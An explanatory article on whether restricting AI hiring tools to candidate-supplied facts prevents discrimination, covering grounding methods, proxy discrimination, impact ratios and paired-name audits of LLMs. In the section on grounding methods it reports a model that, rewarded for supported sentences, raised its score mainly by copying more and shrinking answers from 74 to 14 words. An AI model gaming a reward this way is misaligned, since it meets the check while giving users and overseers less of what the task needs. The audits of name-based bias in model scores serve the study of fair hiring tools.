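# Does Restricting AI to User-Supplied Facts Prevent Discrimination in Hiring?

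## What does restricting an AI to candidate-supplied facts mean, and why might it prevent bias?

Many employers use software to sort job applications before a person reads them, or sometimes instead of having a person read them. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025), a study of Australian employers, cites estimates that about 30% of Australian organisations and 42% of companies worldwide use predictive AI in recruitment. Newer tools often use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. An LLM can rewrite a candidate's résumé, extract the job titles, summarise it for a recruiter or score it out of 100.

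LLMs also make things up, so some developers of hiring tools limit the model to what the candidate has supplied, such as a résumé, an application form or test answers. Restricting an AI's output to statements that its source material supports is called grounding. Some people expect grounding to prevent discrimination as well, meaning worse treatment or worse results linked to a protected trait. Protected traits are characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination in hiring. The expectation is reasonable on its face, because a model that may only repeat true things about a person seems to have little room to be unfair to them.

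### Where the candidate's data enters

"User-supplied" is ambiguous in hiring because the user changes during the process. When an LLM improves a résumé, the user is normally the candidate, although *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) points out that recruiters use the same tools when they coach applicants. Once the candidate applies, the recruiter becomes the user and gives the instructions, while the facts still come from the candidate.

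| Stage | User | What the candidate supplies | What else the model receives | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Candidate, sometimes a recruiter | Old résumé, notes | Job advertisement | New résumé |
| Extract | Recruiter | Résumé or form | List of fields to fill | Job titles, employers, dates, skills |
| Summarise | Recruiter | Résumé or extracted fields | Instructions on length and focus | Short profile |
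| Score | Recruiter | Résumé, fields or test answers | Criteria, sometimes example résumés | A number |
| Rank | Recruiter | Résumés of several candidates | Job description, criteria | An order |
| Explain | Recruiter, sometimes the candidate | The same data as for the score | The score and the criteria | Reasons |

Every later step can depend on extraction. *JobHop v2* (2026), which builds a dataset of careers from résumés, grades extraction field by field and gives the most weight to job titles and employers' names. A date that matches only in the year scores 60 points, while one that matches in both year and month scores 85. Matching only the year may be good enough for statistics on thousands of careers. For a single applicant, though, a wrong month can create an employment gap that never existed, and a later scoring model will treat that gap as a fact the candidate supplied.

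LLMs use more than the résumé to score a candidate. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a screening framework, the prompt gives the LLM a persona, a set of criteria and a few labelled example résumés, and the model returns a score with an explanation. The ranking prompt in *ConFit v3* (2026) has the model compare several résumés with a job description and rank candidates lower the more mandatory criteria they miss. Grounding covers only the facts about the candidate, not the recruiter's criteria or the example résumés.

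### What counts as a supported statement

Researchers usually define support sentence by sentence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, work on systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. A separate checking model estimates the probability that the passages support a given sentence, and the sentence passes if the probability reaches a set threshold. The faithfulness of an answer is then simple:

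faithfulness = sentences that pass the check ÷ all sentences in the answer

In a hiring tool, the résumé replaces the passages. The checker's instructions determine how strict the test is. One checking prompt in *FaithLens* (2025) accepts a statement that the document strongly implies but doesn't state. It is sensible to accept "managed five people" when the résumé has "five direct reports", but riskier to accept "strong leader".

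A support check mostly misses omissions. The scoring guide in *HumaniBench* (2025) counts additions and contradictions as errors but usually allows a missing minor detail if the meaning survives. A model can thus use four lines of a twenty-line résumé, omit the rest and still get full marks. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, describe résumé rewriters that condense eight bullet points into four or five and lose the most distinctive achievements, a loss that a support check alone would not catch. They recorded no such losses in their own test runs without safeguards, so it is hard to know how common the problem is.

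### How developers ground a model

The easiest method is to instruct the model to add nothing that the source does not contain. Takano tested this on ten synthetic résumés, each paired with two job descriptions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the rules, 58 of 60 rewritten résumés contained at least one unsupported claim, and they averaged 6.80 such claims each. Strict factual rules cut the average to 0.92, but half of the résumés still contained an unsupported claim. Each job description also included a plausible requirement that the candidate did not meet. The rewritten résumés implied that the candidate met it in 47% of cases without the rules and 5% with them. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, added at least one unsupported claim to 18 of 20 résumés without the rules.

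Indukuri and Agrawal got a much better result. On 25 synthetic résumés, instructions alone reduced one small model's detected errors from 2.48 per résumé to zero at the least random setting. The results probably differ because the studies counted different errors. Indukuri and Agrawal's detectors look for technologies that did not yet exist, cloud services new to the role, lost bullet points, and altered employers or job titles, so they would miss an invented sales figure. Takano's less favorable figures are the better guide because a second LLM compared each résumé with a full list of the candidate's true claims.

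Another way to ground a model is to extract information into fields, which narrows what the model works from. Equip, a hiring-software vendor, has its AI extract skills, experience and qualifications from a CV and lets the candidate review the fields. It then computes a fit score from those fields and the recruiter's criteria.

A developer can also require the model to cite the line behind each statement. The prompt in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), written for judging texts in general, requires word-for-word quotations from numbered sentences for every quality the model rates, so a text search can confirm that each quotation exists. For candidates writing résumés, the system in *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (Abhinav, 2026) labels each retrieved snippet with its source document and keeps unsourced text out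 of the entries for particular employers. No invented employers appeared in 18 runs, all of them on one person's career history.

An AI model can cite a document that supports its statement without having relied on that document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes support from reliance and reports that up to 57% of citations in its experiments lacked genuine reliance. In hiring, a recruiter may therefore see a low score beside an accurate résumé line when something else produced the score.

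Finally, a developer can check the output against the source. Indukuri and Agrawal's software lists the cloud providers in each job entry before and after rewriting, and restores the original text if the rewrite added one. Takano tested human review, acting as the sole reviewer. This removed every invented identity and cut the average number of unsupported claims from 6.88 to 2.82, but 75% of the reviewed résumés still had at least one unsupported claim. Takano did not test the review and the strict rules together.

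Training a model to pass such checks can backfire. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a model for supported sentences, its faithfulness rose from 87% to 99%, largely because it copied more and wrote less. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. A résumé summary produced that way would be almost perfectly faithful, but what an employer learned about the candidate from it would depend on which few lines the model copied.

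### Grounding, redaction and criteria limits

Hiring vendors tend to combine grounding with two other controls, and people often confuse the three. Redaction removes identifying details, such as names and pronouns, before the AI or a person reads an application. A criteria limit is an instruction specifying which qualities the model should judge, ideally only those the job requires.

Suppose Maria Lopez applies for a bookkeeping job. Her résumé lists six years in accounts, a three-year career gap and a term as treasurer of a women's rowing club. A grounded model may use all of this, including her name, but may not invent an accounting certificate for her. Redaction removes her name and perhaps, if the vendor is thorough, the word "women's". Under a criteria limit, the model still receives her name and the club's but should give marks only for qualifications such as accounts experience.

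Each control can operate without the others. Takano's résumés omitted names for privacy, but the model invented identity details in 6 of 60 unguarded outputs, so redacting the input did not keep the output grounded. The scoring prompt in *FAIRE* (2025), a study of bias in résumé evaluation, asks the model to rate "Cultural Fit & Personal Traits" along with skills and relevance. A model could answer using only true statements from the résumé and still be judging something with no clear link to the work.

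Tests often combine several controls, which makes it hard to attribute a result to any one of them. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), for example, uses a prompt that includes job-related criteria and tells the model not to judge candidates on protected attributes, and it also withholds race and gender.

The same confusion appears in marketing. Equip's page on bias, updated in June 2026, opens with "For AI to discriminate, it needs to know whom it's discriminating against." This is a claim about redaction. Equip argues that its scoring model has no demographic information to act on because the company withholds names, photos, addresses, postcodes and school names. Whether the model stays within the facts of the CV is a separate matter, since a tool could do that perfectly while reading every applicant's name. Equip does not call its AI entirely unbiased.

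### The case for grounding

Restricting a model to candidate-supplied facts might prevent bias largely because a model otherwise fills gaps with patterns from its training data, and those patterns include stereotypes. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites an earlier audit in which GPT produced résumés with "immigrant" markers for Asian and Hispanic candidates. The restriction would rule out any such marker that the candidate had not supplied. Fabrication also affects some candidates more than others. In Takano's test, résumés that spanned two specialties led to 7.92 unsupported claims on average, compared with 6.12 for the rest, and the model distorted the candidate's roles more often when the two fields were farther apart. Takano had only one résumé at each distance and did not examine protected traits, so this is only a hint that fabrication could disadvantage particular groups.

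Grounding also excludes information gathered outside the application. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, allege that Eightfold, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 for large employers, built profiles from social media, location data and internet activity that candidates never put in their applications and could not see or correct. The suit relies on consumer-reporting and unfair-competition laws, not on discrimination law. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists the case in federal court in northern California. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation published in July 2026, describes another platform, Manatal, that offers "candidate enrichment", including the scraping of applicants' public social media. A profile photo or a list of friends can reveal race,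 religion or age, and a properly grounded tool would never receive either.

The restriction also makes errors easier to correct. Sheard notes that candidates struggle to contest the output of AI hiring systems because the systems are opaque and often invisible to them. If a tool draws only on a record that the candidate supplied and can inspect, its output can be checked against that record. For example, if the résumé lists six years of experience and the tool's summary lists four, the recruiter can fix the summary.

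The gain is much smaller for the score itself. A recruiter can check "six years in accounts" against a résumé, but not "72 out of 100". Privacy International submitted identical CVs to Manatal and to another platform, Talenteria, and both gave them inconsistent scores with little or no explanation. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. A candidate who received such a score could verify every fact in the file and still have no basis for challenging it.

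A more basic weakness in the case is its assumption that a candidate's own facts reveal nothing about protected traits. Many of these facts, such as a language, a club or a career gap, are proxies, meaning they are not protected traits themselves but are statistically linked to one. Sheard gives the example of a career gap, which probably has little bearing on how well someone will do the job but is linked to sex, because women do more of the caring, and to disability, because some people need time off for treatment. Maria Lopez's three-year gap is true and she supplied it herself, so a grounded model can still count it against her.

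### Measuring discrimination

Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when a tool gives the same résumé a lower mark under a woman's name. Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, means a neutral-looking practice that screens out one group more than another, whatever the intent. Each has its own legal tests, but the basic statistics for disparate impact need only two formulas:

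selection rate = applicants from the group who pass the stage ÷ all applicants from the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening stage, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a value below 0.8 is a warning sign.

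The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind in part. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026, but the commission had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. The ratio can be calculated with or without the guidelines, since it requires only a count of who applied and who passed. A tool could therefore produce a ratio of 0.67 even if every statement it made about the 200 applicants was true.

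## How can a decision based only on true facts disadvantage a group?

Grounding limits what a tool may state about a candidate, but not which facts it selects, how much weight it gives each one or how it words them. Any of these can disadvantage one group. A grounded summary of Maria Lopez's résumé could open with her six years in accounts or her three-year career gap. A grounded scoring model could deduct two points for the gap or twenty. A profile could describe the gap as "a career break" or "three years without a job", and both would pass a support check. If women have more gaps than men, a tool that deducts heavily for gaps will lower women's scores more often, even if it has no information about anyone's sex.

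### A worked example

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for the same job. The same share of each group would do the job well, and everyone reports their work history truthfully. In group A, 80% of applicants have no career gap, compared with 60% in group B. The AI tool advances everyone without a gap and rejects everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
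| No gap, so advanced | 800 | 600 |
| Gap, so rejected | 200 | 400 |
| Selection rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |

impact ratio = 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

The ratio is below the 0.8 warning line, yet a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, because the disparity comes from the rule.

The rule benefits the employer only if gaps predict performance. Suppose they don't, and 66% of applicants in each group would do the job well, with or without a gap. The tool then advances 1,400 people, 66% of them suitable. Drawing 1,400 names at random would give about the same result, so the employer would lose nothing by dropping the rule.

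Now suppose gaps do predict performance, and equally in both groups: 70% of people without a gap would do the job well, compared with 50% of people with one. The rule now helps the employer, since 70% of the applicants it advances are suitable, compared with 64% of all 2,000. The suitable share now differs slightly between the groups, at 66% in group A and 62% in group B, a ratio of 0.94, but the tool's impact ratio is still 0.75. The rule exaggerates the real difference because it rejects all 600 people with gaps, even though half of them would have done well.

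If gaps predict performance and the groups are equally able, a gap must predict performance differently in each. As before, 70% of group A's members without gaps and 50% of those with gaps are suitable, which gives 66% overall. If 70% of group B's members without gaps are also suitable, 60% of those with gaps must be suitable for the group to reach 66%. That could happen if group B's gaps came mostly from childcare and group A's mostly from dismissals. A model trained on the pooled records of both groups would give everyone with a gap the same 57% chance of being suitable, which is too low for group B and too high for group A.

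These percentages are illustrative. If Sheard is right about career gaps, an employer would gain almost nothing from a real rule based on them.

### How weak proxies combine

A career gap on its own is a weak proxy for group membership. In the example, 400 of the 600 people with gaps belong to group B, so someone who guessed "group B" for everyone with a gap would be right two times in three. Several weak proxies combined can predict group membership much more accurately.

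Suppose the two groups send equal numbers of applicants, and a résumé contains three cues, perhaps a club, a degree subject and a type of volunteering. Each cue is three times as common in one group as in the other. By Bayes' rule, each cue multiplies the odds by three:

odds = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1

probability = 27 ÷ 28 ≈ 96%

One cue gives a 75% probability that an applicant belongs to the group, two give 90% and three give 96%. Multiplying the odds this way works only if the cues are independent within each group, meaning that a person with one cue is no more likely to have the others. Real cues often overlap. A degree from a women's college and membership of its alumnae network are almost the same cue, so the second adds little. The starting odds also matter. If the group makes up only a tenth of applicants, the same three cues give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

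A scoring model can disadvantage one group without calculating any of this. If it deducts a few points for each cue, people with all three lose the most points, and 27 out of 28 of them belong to one group. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) makes the same point about combinations of features that each look innocent alone.

The strength of the combined signal depends on the data. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng and colleagues found that additional electronic health information added little to what was already available about patients' race and ethnicity, and that race remained hard to measure accurately. A large file therefore does not necessarily reveal every trait, and researchers have had to measure separately how well traits can be recovered from résumés.

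### Why removing the protected trait is not enough

Few computer scientists think that keeping the protected trait out of a model's input, known as "fairness through unawareness", works. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), a founding paper on fair classification, calls this approach "fairness through blindness" and attributes its failure to redundant encoding, which means that other data contains the same information as the deleted field. For example, deleting a man's stated sexual preference from Facebook almost surely does not hide it, because an informal study had found that the preferences of a man's male friends predicted his own. The paper was considering months or years of online activity, which contains far more information than a two-page résumé, so the example doesn't establish how often redundant encoding occurs in hiring.

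Withholding group labels from a model can also fail to prevent disadvantage to a group when the model infers nothing. Deleting the labels from all 2,000 applications in the worked example would leave the impact ratio at 0.75, because the rule never used them.

### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case, which predates LLM hiring tools, is an experimental system that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Five people familiar with the project described it to Reuters (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*).

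Amazon's team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of past candidates' résumés, most of them from men. The models learned to give little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing code, so their scores depended more on other words. They gave lower scores to résumés that contained "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher scores to résumés with verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

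These models did not invent facts about anyone. A candidate who wrote "women's chess club captain" had supplied a true fact. The verbs are a subtler problem because they reflect how people describe their work more than what they did. Two engineers could have done the same job and received different scores because one wrote "executed" and the other "carried out".

By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. It edited the models to treat the particular terms as neutral, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not sort people in other discriminatory ways. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people, with results close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they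 had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can learn to penalise people for true facts about them, but it does not show how many women, if any, missed out on a job because of it.

### What counts as proxy discrimination

Researchers agree that proxies can cause discrimination but disagree about what exactly is wrong and when. For Dwork and colleagues, the wrong lies in treating similar people differently. They express fairness as a limit:

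difference in two people's chances ≤ distance between the two people

The distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different the two people are for the task. If two bookkeepers are 0.1 apart, their chances of advancing may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The gap rule breaks this limit when it gives one of two equally able applicants a 100% chance of advancing and the other none.

Dwork and colleagues call measuring the distance between applicants one of the most challenging parts of their approach, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply the measure. An employer who sincerely believes that a career gap makes someone a worse bookkeeper will put the two applicants far apart, and the gap rule will then pass.

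Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whose work links computer science and discrimination law, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that bias can enter a hiring model at several stages (*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, 2015). An employer has to define a "good" employee in measurable terms, and some definitions exclude more of one group than others do. The model then learns from examples, so if managers used to reject graduates of historically black colleges, it may learn to do the same. The data may also be too coarse. For example, a university's reputation is a poor guide to an applicant's skills, and members of some groups attend prestigious universities less often. Finally, a fact may predict performance well and also be closely linked to a protected trait. Restricting the model to user-supplied facts prevents none of these problems, because each can arise from accurate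 data.

Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that the problem exposes a tension between two aims of discrimination law, anticlassification (not sorting people by protected traits) and antisubordination (not keeping disadvantaged groups down). Ignoring protected traits serves the first aim but may do nothing for the second.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, use a narrower definition. For them, a practice that harms one group more than another is proxy discrimination only if it is useful at least partly because of its link to the protected trait. They imagine a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members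 are more likely to carry the variants, so the AI is using membership as a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not using membership as a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mostly on African Americans, because race is not what makes membership predictive.

Prince and Schwarcz propose testing for this statistically by adding the protected trait to the model and checking whether the neutral fact still predicts the outcome. In the insurance example, membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included genetic risk, but would predict them as well as before if it included race.

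The same test applies to Maria's career gap. Suppose an employer's model predicts who will stay for five years, and gaps predict leaving only because women in that firm leave more often. A gap would then predict nothing among women alone or among men alone, and the model would be using it as a proxy for sex. If gaps predicted leaving equally well among women and among men, the rule would still have a disparate impact, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call it proxy discrimination by sex. Goodman's *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* describes a similar problem with a tool that predicts attendance. Even if programmers forbid the tool to screen out people for illness or pregnancy, it is likely to use other facts that stand in for them, because health does affect attendance.

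Under the narrow definition, if gaps predict nothing, the gap rule is not proxy discrimination unless the employer meant to keep the group out, because the rule is not useful to the employer. This is an odd result, since the definition then excludes the most pointless version of the rule.

Tschantz compares these and other definitions according to what each one requires. The table applies four of them to the gap rule.

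| Definition | Requirement | Does the gap rule meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The fact has a statistical link to the trait | Yes |
| Use | The fact also affects the decision | Yes |
| Use with impact | Outcomes also differ between groups | Yes, with a ratio of 0.75 |
| Prince and Schwarcz | The fact is useful because of its link to the trait | Only if that link is why gaps predict performance |

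Correlation alone is too loose a standard, because an auditor who looked hard enough could call almost any fact a proxy. Tschantz also points out that a correlation can be strong in one city and absent in the surrounding state, so a fact might be a proxy among one employer's applicants but not another's. He concludes that "proxy discrimination" has no single clear definition and covers several related concerns. Employers can find problems more easily with the broader definitions and use the narrow one to help explain them.

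Prince and Schwarcz also argue that banning obvious proxies mostly leads an AI to use less obvious ones, as Amazon's staff feared. The argument fits models trained to predict an employer's own outcomes, because training favors any information that predicts those outcomes. It fits less well for an LLM that scores résumés from a prompt, because the LLM's associations come from its general training rather than the employer's records.

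### Separating qualifications from proxies

Selection rates alone cannot tell an employer why two groups score differently. Causal methods try to do so by splitting the effect of a protected trait into paths. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, apply this to AI résumé screening with three paths:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Education and years of experience count as qualifications, and name and address count as proxies. The estimate of the qualifications path for sex is how much average scores would change if education and experience shifted from the values typical of women to those typical of men while names and addresses stayed the same. For the proxy path, names and addresses shift while education and experience stay the same. The direct effect is whatever neither path explains.

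The method requires résumés with known traits and realistic links between those traits and the other details. Yu and colleagues built 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations from US population surveys, name records and employment histories. Eight models, four that read text and four that read images, scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. The combinations of job, format, model and trait (sex or race) produced 120 test cases. In 80 of them the résumé neither stated the trait nor included a photo.

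The trait had a direct effect in 49 of those 80 cases. Chance alone would produce about four at the 95% confidence level that Yu and colleagues used. They conclude that the models inferred the trait from details such as names or education and used it in scoring. Some of the effect counted as direct may have come through the name instead, because the estimation method groups variables with many values into broader categories and can lose details that a model reading the full résumé still has. Either way, the trait affected the score even when the résumé omitted it. Adding a profile photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

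In 6 of the 120 cases, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out. If a model adds three points for men directly and deducts three indirectly, the average scores for men and women match, and an audit of outcomes finds no difference. Another six cases showed an effect only through qualifications, six only through proxies, and 53 through both.

Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias of known size. Rule-based résumés lack the varied careers and writing styles of real ones. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are small or old by late 2026 standards, so the counts are weak evidence of how often current tools behave this way.

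Someone has to decide which facts count as qualifications, and Yu and colleagues accept that this is a value judgement. They treat address as a proxy, yet Evolv, a company whose software predicted staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. According to Barocas and Selbst, Evolv left distance out because residential segregation links it to race, while other companies used it. PopResume has no variable for career gaps, and an auditor who added one would have to decide whether to treat it as a qualification or a proxy before calculating anything.

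### When a correlated fact is a real qualification

Employers can fairly reply that they need to know many facts that are linked to protected traits. Experience is linked to age, for example, and fluent Spanish is linked to ethnicity. But a helpline for Spanish speakers has to consider fluency, and ignoring it would hurt many Hispanic applicants as well as callers. Barocas and Selbst describe models with proxy effects as "too good" because the models accurately detect how unequally the qualities employers want are distributed.

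Ignoring such facts can reduce the number of suitable candidates who advance. In the version of the worked example where gaps predict performance equally in both groups, an employer that dropped the rule and advanced 1,400 people at random would expect 896 of them to be suitable, compared with 980 under the rule. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how relevant a fact must be to justify its use, or how close its link to a trait must be to cause concern. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could, over time, develop caps on a variable's proxy power. US law tests practices with a disparate impact for business necessity.

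An employer has less reason to rely on career gaps if it can measure the qualification directly. If gaps predict poor bookkeeping because skills get rusty, a short bookkeeping test should detect most of the lost skill. Maria could then show that her skills are current, and knowing about her gap would add little to the prediction of her performance. If gaps still predicted performance after accounting for test results, the employer would have a better case for considering them, though not for rejecting everyone who has one.

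To tell whether a fact is a qualification or a proxy, an employer needs performance records for people with and without it in each group. A qualification should predict performance among women and among men separately, and should still do so among people with the same score on a direct test of the skill. Barocas and Selbst warn that past ratings may undervalue members of some groups, so a bookkeeper's error rate is better evidence than a manager's opinion. Such records are hard to get once a tool is in use, because an employer that rejects everyone with an employment gap never finds out how they would have performed. It would need older records, or would have to hire some people despite their gaps.

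These comparisons also require data on the protected trait. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes a paradox in which a decision-maker must ignore protected traits to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. Yang and Dobbie offer a partial solution with two statistical corrections that remove both the direct and the proxy effects of race from a prediction, even when every input is correlated with race. But an employer that has only redacted applications, and no separate record of applicants' sex or race, cannot check whether its tool treats a career gap as evidence of qualifications or as a proxy for sex.

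## Do models treat identical résumés under different names alike?

A paired-résumé audit tests whether a hiring tool reacts to a protected trait, and it doesn't require performance records. The auditor submits the same résumé with only a sign of identity changed, usually the name, and compares the results. Researchers have audited dozens of models this way or with close variants. Some models treat the versions alike on average, while others favor one group, which varies with the model and the task.

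### Why changing the name tests the claim

A paired-résumé audit directly tests whether restricting a model to user-supplied facts prevents discrimination. The model receives only an application, and the two versions contain the same facts about work and education under different names.

Suppose an auditor submits Maria Lopez's résumé under her own name and again as Mark Lopez, and the tool gives Maria 68 and Mark 74. Both versions list six years in accounts and a three-year career gap, so the tool could justify either score with true statements. The difference in a single pair could be due to chance, because an LLM can score the same résumé differently on different runs. Auditors therefore average over hundreds or thousands of pairs. If the résumés with men's names still score higher, the tool is treating people differently because of their sex.

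Maria and Mark have the same career gap, so comparing them cannot show whether the tool deducts too much for gaps. The comparison also cannot detect a tool that ignores names but infers sex or race from other details.

Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the two experiments usually used as the baseline, both of which found racial bias in the human screening that a model would replace. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

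### Audits of earlier models

In a widely cited paper, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to 554 publicly available résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description and counted how many had names from each group. They tested each model on nine occupations, for a total of 27 tests. The models favored white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. When comparing white men with Black men, the models favored white men in all 27.

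The 85.1% figure depends on how Wilson and Caliskan chose the names. To imitate the US population, they picked white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they matched the names on frequency instead, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models were apparently reacting in part to how common a name is, so a Black applicant with a rare name would still lose out.

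Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested eight text-generating models on the real résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, titles and pronouns. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. The models then rated each version from 1 to 5.

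The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. Gaebler and colleagues tried to eliminate this pattern in one of the models, GPT-3.5, but it persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

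An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used a much larger sample, about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned work history, education, skills and names at random, so the groups had the same qualifications on average, but individual résumés were not matched as in a paired audit. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

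Differences of a third of a point matter only near a cutoff. At a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of the résumés reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. If 35% of white men pass, then 33.6% of Black men and 36.7% of Black women do, which gives Black men an impact ratio of 0.92 relative to Black women. That is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but an employer with 10,000 Black male applicants would still turn away 140 who would have passed as white men. An and colleagues later extended the test to five models and reported in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) that all five favored women and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

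### Fourteen models and the reversal

Gao and colleagues copied the 2022 field experiment as closely as they could, with a model in place of the recruiter. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 US job postings, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair differed only in their names. Each of 14 models considered every candidate separately and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

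callback gap = percentage of "yes" for white names − percentage of "yes" for Black names

A positive gap favors white names. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out, so the gap depends entirely on the discordant pairs, where the model accepted one candidate and rejected the other. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a "yes", and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, then:

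callback gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ number of pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the study from 2023, had 953 pairs of the first kind and 443 of the second. The difference is 510, and 510 ÷ 24,024 is 2.12%, so it favored white names by 2.12 points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could plausibly produce such an imbalance:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

For GPT-3.5-turbo this gives 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

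None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although the two smallest gaps are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The table shows selected results, with the share of discordant pairs calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Year | Candidates accepted | Callback gap, in points | Discordant pairs |
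|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16, not significant | 11.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14, not significant | 7.4% |

The last column shows that a model with no significant gap between groups can still be inconsistent. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 11.7% of pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but it had no significant gap because the differences went in both directions and cancelled out. That balance may not matter to an applicant whom the model rejected under one name and would have accepted under another. Gemma-4-31B had a significant gap but was the most consistent of the 14 models. Gao and colleagues used the least random setting, so many of the changed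 answers may be reactions to particular names. However, that setting does not remove all randomness, and nobody has separated the two effects.

The results for sex followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favored women and two showed no clear gap. The largest gap was 5.80 points, from Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model that accepted about 25% of candidates. This implies that it accepted roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

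Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is bigger than the 1.6 points in the field experiment, but a gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate. The model accepted 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio for Black names is about 0.98, a smaller disparity than the 0.67 or so implied by the 2004 experiment's callback rates. The model's disparity looks larger when measured by rejections, since it turned down Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones.

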